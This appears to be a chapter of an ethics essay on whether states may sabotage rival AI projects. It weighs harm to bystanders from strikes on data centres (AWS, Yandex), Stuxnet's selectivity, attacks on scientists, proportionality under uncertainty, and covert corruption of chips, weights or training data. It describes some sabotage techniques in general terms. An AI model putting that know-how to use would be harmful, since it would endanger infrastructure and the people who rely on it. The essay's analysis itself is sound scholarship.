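Most of the people harmed by an attack on a shared cloud site would be its customers. A clinic that rents servers there contributes no more to the AI developer's training run than a family contributes to a drug laboratory in the flat upstairs. People who subscribe to the developer's chatbot help pay for its next model, but their contribution is too remote to make them responsible for what the model does.

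A saboteur who can stop a developer's training run without touching a clinic's servers at the same site passes the test of discrimination. If he has to shut down the whole site, he harms the clinic as a side effect and needs a much stronger reason. If he shuts down the site so that angry customers will put pressure on the developer, he is targeting innocent people, and his act is indiscriminate even if it works.

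A power plant that also supplies a town is a worse target. The operator sells electricity to anyone who pays, and the residents have no connection with the model. They may also suffer more than the developer, because an outage could kill a patient on a ventilator, while a laboratory can restart an interrupted training run. Large data centres usually have backup generators, so the town might lose power while the training continued. The voluntary UN norm on critical infrastructure also counts against attacking a plant that serves the public. A saboteur may treat a generator that serves only the data centre as part of the data centre.

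A chip factory makes hardware for thousands of buyers, most of whom have nothing to do with the feared project. It may also be in a country that is not part of the dispute, as TSMC's factories in Taiwan would be if China and the United States sabotaged each other. Walzer thinks an army may attack workers in their factory if they make what an army needs to fight, such as shells, but not if they make what soldiers need to live, such as food. AI processors don't fit neatly into either category, since the same chip can help to design a weapon or read an X-ray. A manufacturer might be liable if it knowingly builds special chips for an aggressor's targeting system, but it is not liable for selling general-purpose processors on the open market.

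Model weights allow the most precise attack, because a saboteur can in principle delete one model without damaging anything else in the building. If the developer has not released the model, deleting it harms only the developer. If customers already depend on it, deletion harms them too, such as a hospital that built its appointment system around the model. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, deleting its copy achieves almost nothing. Corrupting weights is less precise than deleting them, because it can harm anyone who later uses the model.

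### The wartime test

Lawyers have examined shared data centres most closely in the context of war, and Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 gave them a real case. In an armed conflict, an attacker may target only "military objectives". The standard definition comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and binds even states outside the treaty as customary law. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either test is civilian.

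Whether a data centre may be targeted depends mainly on what it does now and what its users plan to do with it. Just Security stresses that the particular building must serve an army or be certain to do so, so a contract between Amazon and the army is not enough. A site that stores military intelligence or runs military AI would qualify, but one that holds only the personnel records of government park rangers would not. A site where a developer had previously trained a military model would also not qualify if that were its only link to the war, since destroying it would no longer affect the fighting.

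On the prevailing view, an attacker who is unsure whether a building is civilian must presume that it is. Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had struck the data centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. But an attacker has to establish a building's role before attacking it. No public evidence showed that any army was using those sites. If no army was using them or was almost certain to do so, the strikes were unlawful attacks on civilian objects.

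If an army used part of a data centre, the whole building would become a military objective, including the halls that serve only civilians. States and lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must then count damage to those halls as civilian harm. The United States and Israel think it need not if it cannot attack the military part separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks the attacker must count the damage and must also look for a narrower method, such as a cyber operation against particular servers. If an army rents one flat in a block, the American view lets the attacker ignore damage to the other flats, though not the deaths of the people in them. The ICRC's view is more convincing morally, because the other tenants are not part of the army.

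Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, are harsher on Iran and think its strikes were probably war crimes. They add that even military use of the sites might not have made the strikes lawful, because a drone can't pick out one customer's servers. They say that American and Israeli strikes on at least two data centres in Tehran may also have been unlawful, though too little is known to decide. Buzatu, in *Bombing Clouds*, accepts that commercial data centres supporting military AI may sometimes become plausible military objectives. The three analyses agree that an attacker needs to know what a particular building is used for, which outsiders rarely know.

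### Why the wartime test does not settle the matter in peacetime

Passing the wartime test does not make a data centre a fair target in peacetime. The rules of war regulate fighting that is already under way. They let an attacker weaken the enemy's forces without first asking whether anyone on the other side has done wrong, and nobody has that permission when there is no fighting.

Choosing targets that the law of war allows does not make an illegal use of force legal, according to a separate Just Security analysis of strikes on Iran's leaders. A state that starts hostilities by striking a legitimate military objective is still responsible for starting them.

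The wartime test also picks out the wrong projects in peacetime. A data centre that runs an army's supply software contributes to military action, but an army at peace wrongs nobody by keeping itself supplied. The test would protect a civilian laboratory that lets AI systems improve themselves without supervision, since it may contribute nothing to military action, even though its leaders could be endangering everyone. In peacetime, a saboteur has to show that particular people are responsible for an unjustified threat. He should still follow the wartime rule about doubt and the duty to look for a narrower method, since it would be strange to take less care of civilians in peace than in war.

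### Stuxnet as a test of selectivity

Stuxnet is the best-known attempt at a narrow method. Its makers wanted to reach industrial equipment in Iran that was probably not connected to the internet, so they gave the worm several ways to copy itself between computers, including on USB sticks. A 2011 analysis by the security company Symantec found that the worm checked for one specific industrial system before altering the controllers that ran the machinery, and that it hid the changes from the operators. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Stuxnet likely took out 1000 Iranian nuclear fuel centrifuges*, the motor frequencies the worm interfered with matched those of the IR-1, the centrifuge Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz.

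Stuxnet's makers limited how far it could spread. It moved through local networks and removable drives, and a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three machines. Later versions were programmed to stop infecting computers after 24 June 2012.

The worm still spread widely. By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran, and had seen connections from more than 155 countries. The count covered only machines that could contact the attackers' servers, so the true number was probably higher. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to ten original ones at five organisations with a presence in Iran, and thought the worm had escaped through those organisations' dealings with partners. Symantec called the infections elsewhere "collateral damage" and suggested the attackers may have considered them necessary to reach the target.

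The damage at Natanz is fairly well documented, though the evidence is indirect. Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010. Because IR-1 centrifuges often break, Albright, Brannan and Walrond's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) said only that Stuxnet could have been the cause. By October 2011 their organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), was stating it as fact. It also reported that the plant's yield of enriched uranium from a given amount of raw material was about the same as just before the attack. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) summarises the institute's view that the worm slowed the programme but did not stop Iran from stockpiling enriched uranium.

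In *Distinctive Ethical Challenges of Cyberweapons*, Rowe estimates Stuxnet's collateral damage at $2.9 million and compares this to the cost of a human death. Spread over 100,000 computers, the damage would be $29 each. The comparison is useful for adding up costs but misleading about rights, because taking $29 from each of 100,000 people is far less bad than killing one of them.

Acton compares cyber weapons with precision-guided bombs but warns that attackers who can be precise may choose not to be. Many publicly known cyberattacks destroyed whole computers and harmed an unknown number of other users. He adds that the public record may be unrepresentative, since selective attacks are easier to hide. In *Science Under the Gun*, Garren (2016) rejects even selective cyberattacks on Iran because Iran had not attacked anyone and was not about to.

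Stuxnet discriminated well if, as Frowe says, discrimination is about whom the attacker aims at. Its makers aimed at centrifuges and went to considerable trouble to leave other machinery alone. They still put their software on tens of thousands of strangers' computers, which is a real but small wrong. Garren's objection is about just cause, so precise targeting cannot answer it.

Stuxnet is a limited precedent for sabotaging AI, because an AI data centre is harder to single out than the Natanz enrichment plant was. Stuxnet's makers could recognise Natanz by its unusual equipment, since few places in the world run motors the way it did. But a developer may train a feared model on the same processors that another company uses for translation. A saboteur would have to know what the processors were doing at the time, which is much harder to find out than what kind of hardware they are.

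### Researchers

Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, political scientists at Georgia Tech, have collected nearly 100 instances of states targeting nuclear scientists between 1944 and 2025. The closest precedent for peacetime AI sabotage is a series of killings in Iran that ended in January 2012, when a magnetic bomb on a car door killed the deputy head of the Natanz plant on his way to work. News reports blamed Israel and an Iranian opposition group, and some said the United States had helped, which American officials denied.

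The philosopher Tamar Meisels argued in *Assassination* (2014) that scientists who work on weapons may sometimes be morally liable to direct harm. She accepts that they are legally civilians and that the moral arguments against assassination are powerful. But under contemporary just war theory, attackers may treat some civilians partly as combatants if those civilians are responsible for unjust threats, and weapons makers have never had complete protection. It would be odd if a soldier who guards a bomb were a fair target and the physicist who designed it were not. In *Debating Targeted Killing*, a debate with the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, Meisels offers a possible justification for rare killings outside armed conflict, with scientists building weapons of mass destruction for Iran and Syria in mind. Waldron thinks it dangerous and inherently wrong for governments to have a right to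 keep lists of named people to kill.

Garren thinks the killings of Iranian scientists were wrong because a state may use force short of war only if it would also be justified in going to war. A man who has no right to kill his neighbour can't defend kidnapping him by saying that kidnapping is gentler. If killing scientists were acceptable merely because it is less than war, Garren asks, why not kill their spouses, the drivers who deliver materials or the students who plan to join the programme?

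Garren's principle is too strict. It would rule out sanctions, as he accepts, and it ignores proportionality, which can permit a small harm while forbidding a large one. Meisels can also say that a scientist's husband is not responsible for the bomb, though she would find it harder to explain why the driver may not be targeted. But Garren is right about killing, because even if one death is a small harm compared with a war, it is the greatest harm anyone can do to the person who dies.

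He thinks scientists are sometimes legitimate targets. In a just war against Iran, he would allow attacks on scientists knowingly building a bomb for use against the United States or its allies, at least while they were working on it. He would forbid killing a biologist just because someone might turn her research into a weapon. Her work may be extremely dangerous, but she has done nothing to forfeit her right to life, and states can watch her laboratory instead.

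Under the law of war, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's guidance counts an act as direct participation if it is likely to cause military harm or hurt protected people, causes that harm directly, and is designed to help one side against the other. The experts the ICRC consulted agreed that an attacker may not target munitions workers, for example on their way to work. The ICRC treats scientific research the same way, and Völkerrechtsblog relied on that view after Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025.

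Michael Schmitt, who edited the Tallinn Manual, disagreed in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). He thinks a scientist whose work is indispensable to a nuclear weapon may be taking a direct part in hostilities. On the public evidence, he leaned towards finding the Israeli strikes lawful, but said he didn't have enough facts. He would still protect a scientist whose general research merely turns out to be useful for a weapon, because the work must be intended to produce or employ one.

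Most AI researchers could not be targeted under Schmitt's test, even though it is a permissive test meant for wartime. They build general-purpose models and often can't know what a government will later do with them. Physics World argues that Iranian scientists are no more criminals for doing peaceful nuclear research than people in other countries are for working on AI. Someone who tunes a system to select targets for a planned invasion is much closer to Meisels's weapons scientist.

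Necessity would rule out killing the people who build superintelligence, even if it were as dangerous as a nuclear bomb and Meisels's argument therefore covered them. An AI project depends on an enormous machine, and a saboteur who can stop the machine has no need to kill the people who use it. Killing them would not achieve much either. Tobey (2012) judged that attacking nuclear scientists had modest benefits at best, since it might delay a program but would not stop it. The dead might also include people who were trying to make the model safe.

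States can also harm researchers without killing them. Blackmailing an engineer into tampering with her employer's model treats her as a tool and exposes her to ruin and prison, though her only fault may be a gambling debt. Offering her a better job would also slow the project, without wronging anyone.

### Making the targets easier to tell apart

Governments could protect bystanders by keeping dangerous projects separate from civilian facilities. Moffet and Travers say that states have a duty to separate military data centres physically from civilian ones, just as they may not put a munitions factory in a residential area. South Korea built a data centre for defence documents alone, so when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected, according to Just Security. Where separation isn't practical, an army could at least avoid sites that hold health or banking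 data. The same advice would suit a developer training a model that rivals fear. But it may be ignored where sharing facilities is more useful. Israel's army, for example, says that commercial clouds give it capabilities that its own data centres cannot.

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with their missile silos. But most data centres are already in thinly populated industrial areas, according to Moffet and Travers, and distance does not protect a site's customers. Distance therefore works best when the remote site only trains models.

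One objection to remote siting is that it makes an attack more thinkable. A president who would never bomb a building in the suburbs of Shanghai might consider bombing one in a desert, telling himself it was hardly an act of war. Fewer people would die per attack, but there might be more attacks, and any of them could start a war that reached the cities anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe an imagined American superintelligence project in the desert as easy to see by satellite and vulnerable to pre-emptive attack.

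They could reply that this vulnerability is useful, because MAIM works only if states believe that rivals are willing to attack. A developer that keeps its most dangerous work in a city to deter attacks is also using its neighbours as shields, so the objection is not a good reason to build near people. But a state that moves its projects to the desert should expect its rivals to find sabotage easier to justify, so remote siting is not purely a gain in safety.

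A rival cannot tell what goes on inside a facility just because it is remote or in a separate building. Inspections could help rivals tell destabilising projects from everyday services. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty as a model; under it, states let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. They also suggest that AI systems could one day do the inspecting, though they call this idea speculative. Such a system would examine a developer's code on site and report only whether the developer was keeping to agreed limits, so that no human inspector would learn its secrets.

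Inspections would help a great deal if states agreed to them, but they would have to be ongoing, because a data centre that serves shoppers in March could be training a new model in April. Inspectors would also need to agree on what they were looking for, since a company can sell a model to the public and use the same model to automate its own research, which is the work its rivals fear. Inspections meant to show which buildings should be spared could also make sabotage easier by revealing which ones to attack.

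## How should the harm be weighed against the threat?

Sabotaging even a legitimate target will usually hurt some innocent people. To judge whether that harm is proportionate to the threat, a government has to decide which harms and threats to count and how to compare them.

The harms include direct damage, such as burnt-out processors or months of wasted computing. People lose services while the machines are down, and some may lose their data permanently. The rival's AI might also have been useful, in which case its benefits will be delayed or lost. Worst of all, the victim may retaliate, and the exchange could grow into a war. The benefit of sabotage is a lower chance of the disaster or injustice that the saboteur fears. But a laboratory can usually start again, so the saboteur often gains only a delay.

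The harm of sabotage includes the lost benefits of the rival's AI, such as new medicines, which are easy to overlook because they don't exist yet. If a government assumes the model is highly capable when estimating its dangers, it should assume the same when estimating its benefits. A system that could do ten years of weapons research in a month could presumably contribute to cancer research too. The government has a good reason to leave these benefits out only if it expects the developer to lose control of the model before anyone benefits from it.

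### What damaged data centres have done to civilians

Amazon told customers that the Iranian strikes of March 2026 had damaged its sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and disrupted their power supply (Fortune, 2026). Some banking services failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

Cloud companies normally keep several groups of data centres in each region, so that the others can take over if one breaks down. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the strikes defeated the usual safeguards by damaging several sites at once. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. Most customers in Bahrain had done so by April, when trouble at a second group of data centres took the whole region offline.

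On 15 September, Amazon reported losing the data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. The company was still trying to recover the other two zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

The Yandex strikes affected ordinary life more visibly. Within four days in October, Ukrainian drones hit the company's data centres in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. More than 80 Yandex cloud services had problems, according to UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026). IPinfo's *The Internet Brief #1* reports that the share of Yandex Cloud addresses answering its checks fell to about 30 per cent of normal.

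Many Russians pay for things through Yandex Pay. Irina, a blogger in St Petersburg, told NBC News that she had gone four days without access to her money. Her rent was due the day the outages began, and she could not buy food for her small child. Three Moscow taxi drivers could not see or withdraw what they had earned through Yandex's app. NDTV's *Ukraine Strike On 'Russian Google' Leaves Millions With No Access To Money*, which relays these interviews, adds that some people struggled to get into their homes because their digital keys had stopped working.

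The Financial Times found similar trouble in Moscow's courtyards, where the company that ran the entrance gates for many apartment blocks depended on Yandex, according to UNIAN's *Атаки України по дата-центрах "Яндекса" занурили Росію в хаос*. The founder of a travel agency said she had lost her ten-year-old website and probably all its databases, photographs and reviews. Email and payments also failed in Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Belarus, whose people were not the target. Most services started to return fairly soon, but a person close to Yandex's management expected restoring full capacity to take several months.

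The attacks extended beyond Yandex. By mid-November, LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026) counted 12 large data centres belonging to Yandex, the internet company VK and the bank Sberbank, and said that Ukraine had hit six of them in October. LB.ua and Sberbank give different accounts of the effects, and each has an obvious reason to prefer its own. LB.ua, a Ukrainian outlet that plainly approves of the strikes, lists Sberbank among the companies with service problems, while a senior Sberbank representative said that the attack on its site in the Saratov region had not affected operations.

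Russia began striking Ukrainian data centres in late September, on the grounds that Ukrainian military intelligence used them. One strike on a building in a Kyiv business district killed four people and cut off the internet for 100,000 households in the region, according to TechRadar's *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (2026).

A Russian attack on 23 September did much less harm to another Ukrainian company, the website host MiroHost. It destroyed the company's Kyiv data centre, but only about one customer in 20 suffered. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* that MiroHost had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to take over. Russian companies have fewer such options, because Russian law restricts storing data abroad.

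The harm therefore depends heavily on how well the victims have prepared, and an attacker can rarely find that out for every customer. When a fire broke out in a Strasbourg data centre in March 2021, for example, more than 3.6 million websites went down. Many customers lost their data forever because their backups were in the same building, according to DW.

### How much of this applies in peacetime

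These cases are good evidence of who depends on a data centre. A saboteur who shuts down a shared cloud by tampering with its cooling would cut off the same taxi drivers and tenants as a drone strike would, and would find the consequences just as hard to predict. Probably nobody planning the Yandex strikes knew which of Moscow's courtyard gates depended on Yandex.

The cases are much weaker evidence about the amount of damage. Drones burn buildings, which most cyber sabotage would leave standing. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, found that physical attacks in Ukraine seem to have done multiple orders of magnitude more damage than cyber operations against almost every category of target. It also found that Russia's strategists quickly gave up trying to limit collateral damage or make the effects reversible. So even the cyber operations of that war show little about what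 a state could achieve if it tried to be careful.

War also slows repairs, and sanctions slow them further. A researcher quoted in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia* points out that Russia has to import most of its data-centre equipment.

Peacetime sabotage could be worse in one respect, though, because customers may have less chance to save their data. Amazon's customers in Bahrain had several weeks to move theirs between the first damage and the shutdown in April. A covert saboteur gives no such warning, and companies far from any war have less reason to keep copies abroad.

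Cyberattacks can also spoil physical goods. Overnight on 11 October, a cyberattack switched refrigeration systems in hundreds of French supermarkets to defrost, according to IPinfo. This attack is closer to peacetime sabotage than a drone strike is, though it had nothing to do with AI.

Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers do not help us estimate the chance that sabotage would start a war, because the two countries were already fighting. They also do not show what would happen if a saboteur attacked a building used only for training AI. Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that at least two of the Yandex sites ran everyday cloud services as well as AI systems.

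Martin notes that the damaged data centres housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which use American-designed chips that Russia will struggle to replace. He expects the strikes to set Russian AI back further but to have minimal effect on the global race, because Russia may already be three to five years behind the United States and China. Ukraine says it was retaliating, so slowing Russian AI was probably not its main purpose. For a state with that purpose, the benefit would not have justified the harm, because the strikes inconvenienced millions of people to delay a project that was not close to threatening anyone.

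### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government is considering an operation against a rival's training run. All the figures here are invented. The operation has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, the risk of an AI disaster that would kill 100 million people will fall by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9%. Whether or not it succeeds, there is a 0.1% chance that it will start a war that kills 50 million.

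A common way to compare such risks is to multiply the number of deaths by the probability, which gives the expected number of deaths, or the average if the same gamble were repeated very many times:

- Expected lives saved: 0.5 × 0.001 × 100,000,000 = 50,000
- Expected lives lost: 0.001 × 50,000,000 = 50,000

The two sides balance exactly. A small change in either of the small probabilities is then enough to decide the matter.

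| Change to the example | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Success would cut the disaster risk by 0.2 points | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 saved |
| Success would cut the disaster risk by 0.05 points | 25,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 lost |
| The risk of war is 0.2% | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 lost |
| The risk of war is 0.05% | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 saved |

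Doubling the cut in disaster risk makes the operation look worthwhile, while halving it makes it look reckless. Changing the risk of war has the opposite effect. If *r* is the cut in disaster risk and *w* is the risk of war, the balance in this example is 50 million × (*r* − *w*). This is positive whenever *r* is larger than *w*, so the decision depends on which of two very small numbers is larger, and nobody has measured either.

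History would not help much in measuring risks this small. If historians found a hundred comparable operations and none had led to war, they still could not reliably tell whether the risk per operation was 0.1% or 0.2%. The chance of such a peaceful record would be about 90% at the lower risk and about 82% at the higher one. Yet the operation would break even at 0.1%, while at 0.2% it would cause a net loss of 50,000 lives on average.

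The example also leaves out the good the AI might have done. If the ruined model would have led to a drug that saves 20,000 people a year, and the sabotage delays the drug by six months, another 10,000 people die. Those deaths alone would make the operation do more harm than good.

### What a delay is worth

Sabotage rarely removes a danger for good. Stuxnet broke centrifuges, but Iran went on stockpiling enriched uranium. This raises the question of how a delay could produce the 0.1-point cut in risk that the example assumes.

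More time might allow a government to strengthen its defences, researchers to learn how to control the system, or the rivals to negotiate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that six more months would raise the chance of an agreement between the rivals by one percentage point, and that the agreement would remove a 10% risk of disaster. The extra time would then reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points (1% of 10%), which is the figure in the example.

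But suppose the rival discovers the sabotage and is so angry that the chance of an agreement falls by two percentage points. The operation has gained six months and made the disaster more likely. A government that justifies sabotage by the time it will gain should be able to say how it will use that time. If it plans only to push its own project ahead, the delay may not make anyone safer.

Delaying a disaster has some value even if the disaster still happens. If one that would kill 100 million people came six months later, those people would live six months longer, and most of us would be glad of the extra time. But delay is worth much less than prevention, so officials should not count a postponed catastrophe as an averted one.

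The benefit of sabotage may also shrink with each attack. After the Iranian strikes, the Emirates began revising plans for a major AI data centre and considered dispersing its facilities and putting some underground, according to The Times of Israel. A rival whose training runs keep failing would probably take similar precautions, and the next saboteur might need a more destructive method for the same result.

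The total risk of war, meanwhile, grows with each operation. If a state carried out one such operation a year for ten years, each with a 0.1% chance of starting the war in the example, the total chance of war would be nearly 1% and the expected loss almost 500,000 lives.

### Bystanders and intentions

Even if all the numbers were right, adding them up would not settle whether the operation is proportionate. Suppose the operation were also certain to kill ten patients in a hospital that loses power. Ten deaths are few beside 50,000, and an official could offset them just by raising the estimated cut in disaster risk from 0.1 to 0.10002 percentage points. Nobody could know the risk that precisely.

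Most people don't think harms to innocent people can be traded one for one against benefits to others. An ambulance driver taking two dying patients to hospital may not run over a pedestrian blocking the road. If the ambulance carried a cure for a plague that would kill millions, many people would change their minds. So the benefit has to be far greater than the harm before it can justify killing a bystander.

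People who are responsible for a threat have a weaker complaint against being harmed to stop it. Many philosophers call the limit on harming people who have made themselves liable "narrow proportionality", and the stricter limit on harming people who have not "wide proportionality". A director who knowingly runs a reckless project may have to bear a loss of $100 million, but a clinic that happens to rent servers in the same building should not have to lose anything like the same share of its wealth.

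Who benefits also matters. If the danger is a loss of control that could kill people everywhere, the sabotage protects the clinic's patients too. They might well accept a day without online appointments to lower their chance of dying in a catastrophe. If the saboteur only wants to avoid being dominated by the rival, the patients are harmed to protect foreigners, which is harder to justify to the patients.

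Intention also matters. Under the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose. The Yandex strikes show how hard the doctrine can be to apply. Politico reported that Ukraine meant to disrupt Russian military planning and communications. Keir Giles, of the British research institute Chatham House, thinks the campaign's constant aim is to make ordinary Russians understand that they are at war, according to Journal de l'Économie's *Des Russes privés de leurs comptes bancaires et appartements*. The blocked bank accounts were a side effect if Politico is right, but they served the campaign's aim if Giles is.

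One way to tell whether an attacker intends to harm civilians is to ask whether the attacker would be disappointed if civilians were unaffected. A saboteur who only wants to stop a training run would be relieved to learn that a bank in the same building had a backup. If the saboteur wanted angry customers to put pressure on the government, the backup would defeat the plan, and the saboteur would need another target.

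The attacker's intention affects what the attacker does next, even though Irina was equally short of rent money whether or not the attacker meant to harm civilians. An attacker who sees civilian losses as a regrettable side effect has a reason to reduce them, while one who is counting on them has a reason to make them worse.

### Reversible and permanent damage

Temporary harm is usually easier to justify than permanent harm, and when the threat is uncertain, it also makes mistakes easier to correct. A government that interrupts a training run and then learns that the project was harmless can stop interfering, but it could not restore the model if it had deleted the only copy. A reversible operation can therefore be the better choice even when it is somewhat less effective.

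But an operation that does only reversible damage to machines can still permanently harm the people who use them. Amazon's customers could run their services elsewhere, but that did not bring back data they had kept only in Bahrain. Yandex could restore a bank balance, but a tenant evicted in the meantime would still have lost her home.

The saboteur should consider how long people can do without the service. An hour's interruption to a photo archive is trivial, but an hour's interruption to ambulance dispatch could kill people. He should also not be too confident that he can undo the damage, since he won't be there to fix anything that goes wrong, and the operators may make things worse while trying to repair a fault they don't understand.

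### Distant and speculative benefits

The harm from sabotage mostly comes soon, while the benefit may come years later or not at all. The law of war requires attackers to weigh expected civilian harm against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", a phrase Moffet and Travers quote, so a vague hope that the attack will eventually help is not enough.

An equally strict rule for peacetime seems too restrictive. A state could almost never sabotage an AI project, because an unfinished model has not yet done anything. A city may demolish a few houses to make room for a flood barrier, even if the flood comes only once in 500 years. The benefit still counts, although it is distant and may never arrive.

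The city, however, has records of the river as evidence, and it compensates the owners and lets them object before the bulldozers arrive. A covert saboteur has much weaker evidence and can offer neither compensation nor a chance to object. Many of the benefits claimed for sabotage are doubtful because they lack evidence, not because they are far in the future.

It is easy to find extra benefits in an attack one already supports, and claims that the Yandex strikes reduced Russian bot activity on social media are a reason for caution. President Zelensky suggested such a reduction after the strikes. A popular chart seemed to support him, but IPinfo found that it mostly showed Yandex's own search crawler, a program that collects web pages for the search engine. According to the Politico report, independent researchers found no evidence that the strikes had directly disrupted Russian disinformation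 campaigns. In November, LB.ua was still listing fewer bots as a benefit, citing Ukrainian analysts who had seen less coordinated activity. Those analysts may have seen a real decline.

A government that counts a small chance of averting a catastrophe as a benefit must also count small chances of harm, such as starting a war or pushing the rival's research into a less careful secret laboratory. It should leave out commercial gains to its own companies, since these are not part of its just cause.

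### When nobody knows the probabilities

Real officials would have less precise figures than those in the example. Suppose their advisers can say only that *r*, the cut in disaster risk from a successful operation, is between 0.01 and 1 percentage point, and that *w*, the risk of war, is between 0.01% and 1%. The operation's effect could then be anywhere from 495,000 lives saved on average, with the most favourable pair of figures, to 495,000 lives lost, with the least favourable. The calculation is correct in both cases but is almost no help in deciding what to do.

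Some would try to avoid the worst possible outcome. This works when only one choice could lead to catastrophe, as when deciding whether to eat a mushroom that might be poisonous. But sabotage could lead to nuclear war, and waiting could lead to an AI catastrophe, so a cautious official will want to act or wait depending on which danger they are thinking about.

A better response is to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to cause the harm, because sabotage would certainly interfere with other people's property, and perhaps their safety, while its benefit is uncertain. If the estimated harm and benefit are roughly equal, as in the example, the government should not act. It should act only if the case for sabotage still holds under its less favourable estimates, though these need not be the most extreme imaginable.

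Supporters of sabotage can object that doing nothing is also a choice, and that deaths in a disaster matter as much as deaths in a war. This objection is serious when the danger is close and nothing but sabotage could stop it. It is weaker when a government could still negotiate, ask for inspections or gather better intelligence, because waiting may then let it decide on evidence rather than a guess.

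There are also two practical reasons to lean against action. Officials who have spent a year preparing an operation are unlikely to choose pessimistic estimates of its effects. And if several governments could each sabotage the same project, the one that most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to go ahead, even if all the others have sensibly decided against it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A government that alone thinks an operation is worthwhile should consider whether it knows something the others don't or has overestimated the benefits more than they have.

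Nobody can calculate the chance that a spoiled training run will lead to war, but officials can often find out whether a hospital uses the same building, whether a neighbouring country relies on the service and how long repairs would take. If an operation would do too much harm on those facts alone, the government can reject it without estimating the chance of war. If it can't find out who would lose service, it should not assume that nobody will.

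## Is secretly corrupting chips, software or training data worse than shutting systems down?

A government that shuts down a data centre can at least try to find out who uses it. It is much less likely to find out whom a corrupted product will harm, because an owner may resell a doctored chip and a developer may pass a poisoned dataset on to hundreds of others.

A mechanic who doesn't want a customer to drive could refuse to repair the car, let down its tyres, or hand it back with brakes that will fail. Refusing is normally his right. Letting down the tyres is wrong, but the customer notices at once and takes the bus. The faulty brakes are far worse, because the customer drives off trusting them and may hit a pedestrian.

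A state that wants to hold back a rival's AI has much the same three options.

| | Refusing to sell chips | Disabling machines | Supplying corrupted chips, software or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival | Keeps what it has, and knows it must buy elsewhere or build its own | Loses working time, equipment or data, and usually knows it | Keeps investing in something that will fail |
| Third parties | Other would-be buyers go without | Customers lose service until the machines are back | Anyone who later relies on the product may suffer, without warning |
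| Trust in suppliers | Buyers learn that supply depends on politics | Buyers doubt the security of that site | Buyers can't tell which goods are sound |
| Putting it right | Lift the ban | Repair the machines | Find the fault first, then every copy of it |

A shutdown can do more harm than corruption. Cutting off a hospital's servers could kill someone, while a slightly slow chip might only annoy its owner. But people can respond to a shutdown. A hospital that loses its servers goes back to paper records, whereas one that trusts a faulty model's advice on doses has no reason to check it.

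### The Farewell Dossier

During the Cold War the United States both refused to sell technology to the Soviet Union and secretly supplied it with faulty goods. Gus Weiss, an American official, helped with both. Weiss (1996) recounts in *Duping the Soviets* that he ran a study for President Nixon on which computers Americans could prudently sell to communist countries. In March 1974 Nixon followed the study's recommendation and banned exports of the most powerful ones. The Soviet Union then had to build such machines or steal them, and the KGB already had a unit for stealing Western technology.

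In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated what the unit collected, gave French intelligence 4,000 documents about the unit's work. The documents named more than 200 of its officers and showed which products it still wanted. The French called Vetrov Farewell. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to CIA director William Casey that the United States supply those products itself, in versions that would look genuine but fail later. Casey liked the idea, and American companies helped prepare the goods.

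According to Weiss, doctored computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went onto a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. He says the Soviets never detected the programme and it was a great success, but it was his own idea. He also describes a more damaging measure that involved no faulty goods. After the CIA warned NATO governments about the unit, they expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, and the unit's operations in Europe collapsed.

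Weiss's article mentions neither doctored software nor an explosion. That famous part of the story comes from a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, who had served with Weiss on the National Security Council. According to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*, Reed wrote that the CIA had rigged the control software for a Siberian gas pipeline. He said that in 1982 this caused "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space", though it injured nobody.

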